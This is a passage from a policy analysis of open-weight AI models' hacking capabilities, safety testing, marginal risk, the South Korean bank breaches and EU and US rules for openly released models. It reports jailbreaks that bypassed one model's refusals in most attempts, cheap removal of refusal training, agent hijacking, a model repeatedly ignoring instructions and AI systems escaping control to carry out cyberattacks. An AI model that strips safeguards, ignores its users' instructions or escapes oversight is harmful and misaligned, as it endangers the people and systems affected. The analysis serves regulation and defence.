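CAISI combines results from several tests into one scale, on which a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time. A threshold on this scale would probably hold up better than one based on a raw benchmark score when testers replace a benchmark. But the score needs to draw on enough tests. K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error was wider than other models'.

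Computing costs are a minor obstacle. AISI spent roughly $85 on one long run on The Last Ones with Anthropic's Opus models, and estimated the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' prices. Paying experts to build the simulated networks and interpret the results probably costs more.

Time for testing is scarcer. CAISI finished its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. The assessment of Moonshot's K3 came out a week after the model went online and four days before the weights were due, but the institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Publication can take longer than testing. The former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's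 leaders could not decide what to do with them.

The tests also err in both directions. The Last Ones has no defenders and contains a deliberate route to the target, so success there overstates the danger to a well-run company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Hacking tests also don't measure other dangers. CAISI reports that when it put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2, the model's safeguards blocked fewer of them than those of American reference models did. That result reflects the model's willingness to answer, which users can change, more than its knowledge of biology.

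### GLM-5.3 and the April frontier

AISI warned in July 2026 that open models might not repeat the jump in hacking skill that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had made in April. By September, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had come close. CAISI reported on 17 September that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), concluded that the model could build complete attacks without human help.

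Vonk (2026) collects Anthropic's figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be chance. On a harder set of 100 tasks involving open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero. In a separate exercise, a researcher used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on a popular browser from previously unknown flaws, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention over a day.

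Anthropic treats the rise from zero to 4% as crossing a threshold. A handful of successes is limited evidence for that, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's. However, others found a change in the same direction. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular, the firm's best result for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which matters to legitimate users who give it access to company systems.

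GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview but is still behind today's best closed models. In the July tests, the best American models took control of the target in about half the samples on ExploitBench, far more often than GLM-5.3 or Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's tests, though the set-ups may have differed. In November, the US House Homeland Security Committee and a second House committee declared that the assumption of a safe six-month gap no longer holds in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3's weights were released four to five months after Mythos Preview, which is less than six months but within the range of four to seven months that AISI had already measured in July.

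### Combining compute and capability

Compute works best as an early filter. A developer whose model exceeded a set amount of compute would have to notify an authority and run an agreed set of tests, and the results would determine its further duties. A model below that threshold would enter the same process if tests by its developer or a public institute showed that it performed as well as a model that already carried duties. GLM-5.3 would have qualified by August 2026, when Z.ai announced it with cyber benchmark scores from its own tests.

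The rules need to explicitly count a new version as a new model even if the base is unchanged. Otherwise, GLM-5.3 would have inherited GLM-5.2's results. They should also explicitly set the capability threshold some way below the level that would worry a regulator, since tests can underestimate a model and users will keep improving it after release.

### Marginal risk

If a model crosses the threshold, the decision to publish it depends largely on marginal risk, the harm the release would enable beyond what people can already do. If criminals can get the same help from another downloadable model or from existing hacking software, publishing one more model adds little risk. OpenAI reasoned this way when it judged gpt-oss not substantially more dangerous than other available models.

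Özcan and colleagues object that every release raises the baseline for the next. On The Last Ones, K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average, which Moonshot could have called a modest addition. Two more gains of that size would give the public the full ability of July's best closed models, even if no release was much more dangerous than the one before it. A standard could avoid this by fixing the baseline, say to the models available at the start of the year, and moving it only after defenders have had time to respond.

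A release decision should compare a model with what criminals can otherwise obtain, so a closed model with working safeguards should not count as an equivalent. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. GLM-5.3 may therefore have added a great deal to what a criminal could obtain in August 2026, even though it added nothing new compared with the best model in existence. The decision should also take into account the gain to defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge.

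### The bank breaches in South Korea

Marginal risk is hard to measure even after an attack. In late September and early October 2026, intruders broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) calls this the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Shinhan Bank counted about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026).

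The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the American security firm CrowdStrike traced intrusions to someone using ARTEX, a free Chinese-made AI tool for security testing. The attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a closed American model, both through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. Nobody has confirmed the attacker's identity or the full extent of the theft.

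The two House committees call the case an early warning. It is good evidence that AI now helps criminals break into banks, but weaker evidence about open release. The attacker also used a closed model, and may have rented DeepSeek's model from a host that could have closed the account. ARTEX is ordinary software, which no threshold for AI models would cover. The attacker did not rely mainly on GLM-5.3, which CAISI had ranked highest two weeks earlier. Price or convenience may have mattered more than capability, so a standard that covers only the most capable open model could miss the one that criminals prefer.

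### Testing the model an attacker would have

A developer that tests only the version it plans to publish is partly measuring refusals, which are easy to bypass. Anthropic's testers used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals altogether. Vonk estimates that this costs about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, and the House committees estimate a few thousand dollars in computing.

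The developer should also test a version modified as an attacker would modify it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The standard has to specify how much effort goes into the modification. A budget of $1,200 would only match what a criminal might spend, and a company that trains frontier models can easily afford ten or twenty times that. The testers should also connect the model to attack software, as the person behind the Korean breaches did.

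Tests of the original version remain useful because most honest users will run it. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant than other Chinese open models to agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. A hospital choosing a model would want to know that, though this resistance doesn't limit what an attacker can do with a private copy.

### Making dangerous skills harder to recover

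Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, whereas filtering the training data keeps it out, so anyone who wants to add it has to collect the material and train the model on it. Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test by only 9.5 points, probably because a model that can program well needs little extra instruction to find flaws in programs. Filtering may reduce dangerous capabilities more in fields that depend on specialised facts, such as parts of biology.

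Özcan and colleagues describe three techniques that aim to make safeguards last:

- Tampering Attack Resistance builds in defences that should survive attempts to disable them.
- Deep-Lock encrypts the parameters, so that only people with a key can modify the model.
- Machine unlearning tries to erase selected knowledge or behaviour after training.

They concede that all three methods are at an early stage. Critics have found that such methods either damage a model's useful abilities or fail against a determined user, and it is unclear whether unlearning works at scale or survives retraining. If encryption lets only approved users change a model, that model is not open in any sense the G7 or OSI had in mind.

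A standard shouldn't prescribe any of these methods yet, but it could call for measuring how durable a safeguard is. Testers would try to restore the dangerous skill and report the computing cost, the amount of new training data and how much of the skill came back. By that measure, a safeguard that costs $1,200 to remove is weak, and a developer that raised the cost to $1 million could demonstrate a measurable improvement.

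### Staged release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skill (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It spent those two weeks on safety evaluation with vetted security partners (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

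It also described several layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training was built into the downloadable weights.

A waiting period before a model's weights are released can allow time to test the model or to repair software it could attack. Two weeks may be enough for a prepared institute to test a model, if it gets access on the first day. CAISI published its GLM-5.3 assessment almost five weeks after the announcement, too late to influence the release. Repairing software takes much longer. Participants in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and they had more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. A drafter should say which purpose the delay serves and let a bad test result extend it, because if the upload date is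 fixed, the tests can only warn people.

### Safety reports and signed files

A published safety report lets outsiders check a developer's reasoning. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on the hacking benchmarks ExploitBench and CyberGym. Meta released Llama 4 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. Özcan and colleagues recommend the safety case, a format AISI has worked on, in which the developer makes precise claims about safety and supports each with evidence and argument. For an open model, the central claim would have to be about the model after it has been modified. The report can include scores, methods and the cost of removing safeguards, while the details of working attacks go only to the authorities and those who can fix the software.

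Signed provenance protects buyers only from copies of a model that someone has tampered with after the developer signed it. The developer computes a short digital fingerprint of the model file, which changes if even one weight changes, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then check a downloaded copy against the signature. The signature doesn't protect buyers from faults the developer put in the model, and it doesn't stop an attacker, who has no reason to check it.

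Signatures would also help trace which products contain which model. The House committees complain that companies can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The original signature no longer matches an adapted model, so whoever publishes one would have to sign it again and name the original. Honest companies would do this if customers asked, but others would not disclose the source.

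### What fails after publication

The following table sets out what the main safety measures can still achieve once the weights are public.

| Measure | While the model is closed | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring users and closing accounts | Works on all use | Works only on the developer's own service |
| Screening prompts and answers | Works on all use | Anyone running a copy can leave it out |
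| Refusal training | Stops casual misuse | Users can remove it cheaply |
| Repairing a weakness | Reaches every user | Old copies stay in circulation |
| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Impossible |
| Filtering training data | Removes part of a skill | Lasts until someone trains the skill back in |
| Testing a modified version | Can stop the release | Can warn defenders |
| Signing the files | Little needed | Lets users check where a copy came from |

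A standard that copied the duties of closed developers would demand things that an open developer can't do, such as reporting how all its users behave. Drafters can limit the monitoring duty to services that the developer runs itself and put more weight on tests before release. An open developer can still carry out some duties after release, such as testing the model as attack tools improve, warning users about new weaknesses and offering a corrected version, though nobody has to install it.

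### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues would turn these measures into a system in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that openness is safe. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download the weights. They compare this to dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which give approved scientists access to genetic and medical data under security rules. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

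The paper proposes that national AI safety institutes develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology, because it judges formal international certification too slow. It doesn't set the thresholds itself, and agreement will be hard. It describes two reports on biological misuse, by the US National Academies of Sciences and the research organisation RAND, which both concluded that the AI of the time could not create a biological threat without expert help. But the National Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools and RAND at general language models, and RAND saw far more urgency. A regulator could therefore have cited RAND's report to justify acting, or the National Academies' report to justify only monitoring the risk.

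If an approved researcher leaks a model file from the restricted tier, everyone gains the ability that the tier was meant to contain, whereas a leaked patient database harms mainly the people in it. Restricted releases do leak, as Meta's first LLaMA model did. A sandbox is therefore safer, although some research on removing safeguards needs the actual weights.

Another, more general objection is that delaying release mainly helps the developers who don't delay. If a careful company waits three months while a rival publishes an equally capable model at once, the wait protects nobody, because attackers use the rival's model, and the careful company may lose its customers to the rival.

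Delaying a model's release protects the public only until someone else publishes an equivalent, so the value of a delay depends on how far ahead the model is. A waiting period for general capability would achieve almost nothing for an American developer far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, but for Moonshot, the leading open developer, it could keep a new skill out of circulation until its rivals catch up. Short delays also seem commercially bearable, since Z.ai accepted two weeks and Moonshot waited almost as long with K3.

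The waiting period should therefore apply only to a model that is clearly more capable in some dangerous field than those people can already download. Developers of other models would still have to test them and publish the results, which is a small burden. One flaw is that if a single developer releases a model without waiting, the others no longer have to wait to release models at that level. But by then the capability is available to anyone, and holding back the careful developers' models would not remove it.

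## What EU law can require of an openly released model

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, already imposes some of these duties. It applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The European Commission has had the power to enforce its rules for these models since 2 August 2026, and does so through its AI Office. The Act borrows its methods from product safety law, which relies on authorities being able to find the manufacturer and on the manufacturer being able to recall a faulty product. The developer of an openly released model may have no office in Europe, and it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

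### When a published model comes under the Act

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as a rough test, if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk. If all its parameters are active, Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters, would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 600 billion training tokens, a small fraction of the number DeepSeek used for V3. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model may qualify with less than 10^23.

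A developer that uploads weights to a public hub such as Hugging Face, where people in the EU can download them, has placed the model on the EU market. The developer, not the hub, is then the model's "provider", the Act's word for whoever carries the duties. This applies even to a free download if the developer supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Moonshot sells access to the models it publishes, so it would find it hard to deny that its releases are commercial. A university group might have a better case that its releases are not. If a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider instead.

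The guidelines treat everything that a developer builds on one large pre-training run as a single model. GLM-5.3 shares its base with GLM-5.2, so it would be a later stage of the same model, even though it is much better at hacking. If the model posed systemic risk, Z.ai would have to keep reassessing that risk, so the new version would still face some scrutiny.

But the rule could prolong a grace period. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the law firm WSGR explains. This grace period covers Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. A developer could argue that it also covers a new version built on a base model released before August 2025, and a joint standard should rule that argument out.

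### What the open-source exemption removes

The middle column below assumes that a model meets the Act's conditions on licence, payment and publication.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is based elsewhere | No | Yes |
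| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the authorities | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | Yes |

The copyright policy must include a way to find and respect the opt-outs that rights holders have declared. The training-data summary must follow the AI Office's template, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. In March 2026, an AI Office official complained that larger companies were hesitant to share information, including the summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

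EU legislators justified the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use already provides much of the transparency the required documentation is meant to ensure. Neither reason concerns how dangerous a model is, so the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as Osborne (2025) warned open-source programmers in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*.

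The exemption covers technical documentation, which, according to the European Commission, includes the computing resources used in training. A developer that considers itself exempt therefore doesn't have to record the figure that largely determines whether it is exempt. The AI Office can ask for the figure, but it first has to suspect that the developer is wrong. A standard could fix this with little effort by requiring every large developer to publish its training compute, whatever the licence.

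### How a model comes to pose systemic risk

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The notice must give the compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate. The duty can arise before training starts, so the AI Office may hear of a model long before its release, but the Act doesn't require the developer to wait for an answer before publishing.

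The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. The Commission says the criteria include capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools. GLM-5.3 looks like a natural candidate, since its compute is roughly estimated at a third of the threshold and several testers have documented its hacking skill. No such designation is publicly known. If the Commission did designate it, Z.ai's extra duties would begin when the Commission informed the company, months after the weights became public.

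A developer above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced. It can't use its safeguards as grounds for rebuttal, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. The argument may suit open developers well, because the Act refers to capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. Moonshot, for example, could point out that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 16 points below GPT-6.2 Astra.

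The Act compares a model with the frontier, not with what people can already download, so an open model could fall outside the category even as it makes a dangerous skill available to criminals. The Commission can respond by designating the model based on its impact. It can also add benchmarks to the classification through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. A fixed set of dangerous capabilities, agreed with the US, could enter EU law that way.

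### The Code of Practice and published weights

The Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against that limit and releases it only if the risk is acceptable. The company makes this decision without approval from the AI Office, but sends the office a report by the time the model goes on the market.

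One provision that is particularly demanding for open developers requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as jailbreaking (getting past refusals with clever prompts) and fine-tuning, and the developer must take its release plans into account. Vonk estimates that users can remove GLM-5.3's refusal training for $1,200. Refusal training that is so easily removed would hardly be enough if the model's underlying skills were dangerous. The developer would have to use a more durable safeguard or show that the model posed an acceptable risk even without its refusal training.

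The duty to protect a model's weights from theft necessarily ends when the developer publishes them. The duty to report serious incidents continues, but the developer of an open model will usually learn of an attack from the police or the press.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the best-known company to refuse. The European Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developer. The Commission has since said that most of the relevant providers have signed. That is true of closed models but doesn't describe the November ranking of open ones well. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties, but they must show another adequate way of meeting them and can expect more requests for information.

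The Code is also a stopgap that developers can rely on until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Developers who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Such a standard is probably the best way to give transatlantic testing rules legal force in the EU. If European standards bodies adopted the same tests as their American counterparts, a developer could test once and use the results in both markets, and the EU would not have to amend the Act.

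### When someone else modifies the model

Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The guidelines suggest treating a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others.

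This protects small companies that adapt a model to their own work, but it also misses people who remove safeguards. At $2 an hour, $1,200 buys about 600 hours on a high-end AI chip. If the chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, that comes to:

600 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP

A third of the rough estimate for GLM-5.3 is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1,300 times as much. So the people who publish "uncensored" versions of such models use far less compute than the threshold.

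The one-third figure is only an indication of the underlying test, which is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could argue that removing a dangerous model's safeguards is such a change, however little compute it takes, although volunteers who publish under pseudonyms may not be engaged in commercial activity. A standard should include a separate rule for anyone who publishes a version of a high-risk model with its safeguards deliberately removed. Regulators would find it easier to reach the hubs that host such files than the people who make them.

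A company that crosses the one-third threshold usually has to document only its own changes. But if the original model had systemic risk, the company takes on the full systemic-risk duties for the new version and must notify the Commission.

### What the AI Office can order

The AI Office's mildest formal power is to demand documents and information by a deadline. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the demand goes to the provider or its representative and must state its legal basis and purpose. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code.

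The AI Office can then request the measures listed on the European Commission's *Article 93* page. It can tell a provider to meet its documentation and copyright duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine. The AI Office can request that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious concern. Under the article's wording, restriction, withdrawal and recall need only be necessary and appropriate, so in an emergency the AI Office may be able to act before it has finished testing. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

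The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for ignoring an information request or refusing access, but the European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the 3% or €15 million maximum for these breaches too. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

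The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if these fail. That may work with companies that want to sell in Europe. It is less suitable for a developer about to publish a dangerous model, because a dialogue that ends after the release is too late to prevent it.

The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments adopted in 2026, left these powers in place. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that the amendments also ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. These bans apply to finished systems rather than to models on their own. They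 still matter for open models because a free and open-source licence does not exempt a system from them.

### What recall can mean for copied weights

In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents. OpenAI could recall a closed model in minutes by switching it off for European users.

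The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, though not separately for models. Withdrawing a system means preventing further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer can partly withdraw open weights by deleting its own download page, closing its API to European customers and asking hubs to remove copies. Each step makes the model a little harder to get, which may put off casual users.

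A developer can't fully recall a model once people have their own copies. It could still publish a corrected version and tell the companies it knows are hosting the model to stop. Moonshot could reach hosts more easily than Z.ai could, because Moonshot's licence has a hosting clause. Z.ai's MIT licence gives it no list of users and no practical way to revoke their rights.

A partial recall would work best against faults that honest users want to avoid, such as a hidden weakness that lets outsiders take over an AI agent. A hospital, for example, would install the corrected version. The AI Office should therefore judge a recall by how many legitimate users it reaches. It should not count a recall as a safeguard against deliberate misuse, because a ransomware gang would ignore the notice and might even choose the recalled version because of it.

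### A laboratory with no office in the EU

Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and uploads the weights to Hugging Face under the MIT licence without telling the Commission. It has no office, representative or assets in the EU. By the time it uploads the weights, it has broken several rules, including the duties to notify the Commission and appoint a representative. Apart from the two-week notification period, the timings below are estimates of how quickly a determined AI Office could act.

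| Time after upload | What the AI Office can do | Whom it deals with | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Download the model, start testing and estimate its compute | Its own staff and outside experts | The laboratory may not have published its active parameters or training tokens |
| Week 2 | Offer a dialogue and send a formal information request | The laboratory in China | No EU representative has to reply |
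| Weeks 3–5 | Finish initial tests and designate the model as posing systemic risk | The laboratory | The Commission needs evidence that the model qualifies |
| Week 6 | Repeat the request and warn of a fine | The laboratory | It may ignore this too |
| Weeks 7–10 | Request restriction, withdrawal or recall | The laboratory | It controls only its own pages and services |
| Month 4 onwards | Send preliminary findings, hold a hearing and impose a fine | The laboratory | The EU has nothing to seize |

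Openness helps the AI Office in the first weeks. It would need the developer to grant access before it could test a closed model, but it can download an open one. CAISI took 22 days to test GLM-5.2, which suggests that the AI Office could have useful results within a month. It could pass them to European software companies and hospitals while the legal case was still at an early stage. But the download doesn't include the training data, the developer's own tests or any record of how the developer decided to release the model.

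The case stalls when the AI Office needs something from the laboratory. The repeated request in week 6 follows a procedure that Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes. If a laboratory doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine. Courts in EU countries would enforce that fine, but Chinese courts have no duty to. The threat of a fine would matter more to a laboratory that sold, or hoped to sell, API access to European businesses.

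The AI Office would have more success with companies inside the EU, but most of its powers over models apply only to providers. Hugging Face isn't the provider of a model that someone else uploads, so the AI Office could ask it to remove the file but could not order it to under Article 93. The same is probably true of a cloud company that hosts an unchanged copy. National authorities might instead be able to use the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It lets them order hosting services to act against illegal content, and its definition of illegal content may be broad enough to include a model supplied in breach of the AI Act. Nobody is known to have tried this with model weights, and Hugging Face could reasonably argue that the breach lies in the laboratory's conduct, not in the file.

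European companies that build products on the model have duties of their own. National authorities supervise most of these products, while the AI Office supervises those made by the developer of the underlying model. A regulator could act against a Belgian company whose chatbot fails to tell users they are talking to an AI, but that would not reduce the model's ability to hack.

A standard could fill the gap by requiring large hubs and hosts to check, before offering a model above the threshold, that its developer had notified an authority and named a representative. The check would take minutes and would give the developer a commercial reason to reply. Determined developers could still distribute weights through file-sharing networks, but most businesses would not look for them there.

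### Enforcement so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. The questions about theft and monitoring fit closed models much better than open ones. More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright because they had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions.

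The Commission did not name the recipients. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, but Cornelißen reports that the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received formal requests. Cornelißen also reports that the requests went mainly to companies without informal contact with the AI Office. Some Chinese developers may well lack such contact, but nobody has confirmed that any of them received a request.

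OpenAI and Anthropic got demands for information by October, after AI systems had escaped their control and carried out cyberattacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies are American, and the incidents involved closed models.

EU agencies are evaluating Chinese open models on secure infrastructure (Ofonagoro, 2026, *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*). *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) connects the tests with plans to speed up the EU's response to cyberattacks. The agencies appear to be trying to learn what the models can do, not to build a case against their developers. No publicly known enforcement case has yet concerned an openly released model, so the stalling points above remain predictions.

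### Whether the exemption favours Chinese developers

Paisley argues in *Weaponizing openness* that lighter EU rules for open models could help Chinese developers spread their models with less paperwork than their Western rivals. Paisley also believes that China promotes open models partly to take advantage of such rules. Paisley wrote before the Code of Practice was final.

The exemption helps Chinese companies less than this suggests. It depends on the licence, not the developer's nationality, so IBM's Granite models can benefit as much as GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 does not qualify because of the hosting clause in its licence. The exemption removes only the duties to prepare two sets of documents and appoint a representative, a small saving for a company that can afford to train a large model. Commercial motives, such as winning users who would not trust a Chinese API, explain open releases at least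 as well as the exemption does.

The exemption from appointing an EU representative favours foreign developers, however. A European company never needs a representative, and a large American company with a Dublin office can appoint one easily. The exemption matters most to developers with no European presence, which may include many Chinese ones, and it leaves the AI Office with nobody in the EU who must answer its enquiries about them. Ending this exemption for large commercial developers would burden them little. It would require an amendment to the Act, but the change would treat all foreign developers alike.

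The compute threshold probably helps Chinese developers more than the open-source exemption does. A model trained efficiently enough to stay below 10^25 FLOP, as DeepSeek-V3 was, can avoid the safety duties even without the exemption. Paisley acknowledges that the Commission can designate such models, but doubts that it has the capacity to assess so many. Paisley also wants regulators to consider a model's country of origin. That may make sense for a power grid operator worried about hidden instructions, but a criminal can misuse a French model just as they can a Chinese one, so safety duties should depend on capability.

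### The size of the AI Office

The doubt about capacity is well founded. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people days before it began. If they worked only on the 11 developers in the November ranking of open models, the unit would have about three people for each and nobody for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, a figure that may reflect a different date or way of counting.

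Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still facing criticism in October 2026 over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

The AI Office has some outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which had only recently held its first meeting. It also lists a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on general-purpose models. The channel for businesses could be useful for open models, since a European company that has worked closely with a Chinese model may notice missing documentation or a dangerous capability before a regulator does.

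Sharing test results with other governments would save more time. British and American testers assessed Kimi K3 together, and the AI Office could have used their results to decide whether the model needed closer attention. A transatlantic agreement should at least give the AI Office such results on the day they are ready, in a form it can use as evidence.

### Two proposed laws aimed at buyers

The Commission has also proposed two laws that would influence who uses a model, which is easier than controlling a developer abroad. According to the Commission, the revised Cybersecurity Act would create a framework for limiting the role of high-risk vendors in critical digital infrastructure. This suits telecom equipment, which a supplier installs and maintains, better than open weights. An electricity company can download a Chinese model, run it offline and never deal with the vendor again. The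 vendor then can't read the company's data or switch off the service, but the weights could still contain a hidden weakness.

Lawmakers would have to decide whether the restriction applies only to models bought from the vendor or to the weights themselves, however they were obtained. The narrower rule might not cover free downloads. Under the broader one, authorities would need to trace the weights through every adapted and renamed version, and decide how much retraining by a European company makes a model European.

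The Cloud and AI Development Act would require governments to assess the sovereignty risks of their cloud and AI purchases, and to choose European alternatives where necessary. It is unclear how an open Chinese model would fare. The supplier is foreign, but a ministry that runs the model on its own servers may control it more fully than an American model it rents through an API. Governments could reasonably rate the Chinese model higher on continuity of service and the American one higher on trust in the developer.

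Neither law was in force when the Commission described them in June 2026, and OpenUK expects the dispute over the procurement rules to last well into 2027, so neither is a reliable basis for a standard that has to work sooner. Once in force, they would protect the public bodies and infrastructure operators that have to follow them, but they would not stop an attacker from using the same model against everyone else.

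## What US law can require of an openly released model

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. No known federal law requires a developer to test a model before publishing its weights. Federal powers mostly apply to organizations that deal with the developer, such as the agencies and contractors that buy its software and the companies that host it. Unless Congress passed a new law, the US would have to apply any standard agreed with the EU through those customers and hosts.

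### From monitoring to promotion

The Biden and Trump administrations had very different views of AI regulation, but both declined to restrict open models. Under President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's 2024 report recommended monitoring the risks and preserving the option of restrictions if evidence of risk grew. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted open models on the grounds that businesses and researchers need them and that they could become global standards. It left the decision to publish with the developer. It also called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for security risks, and Chinese models for agreement with the Communist Party's positions.

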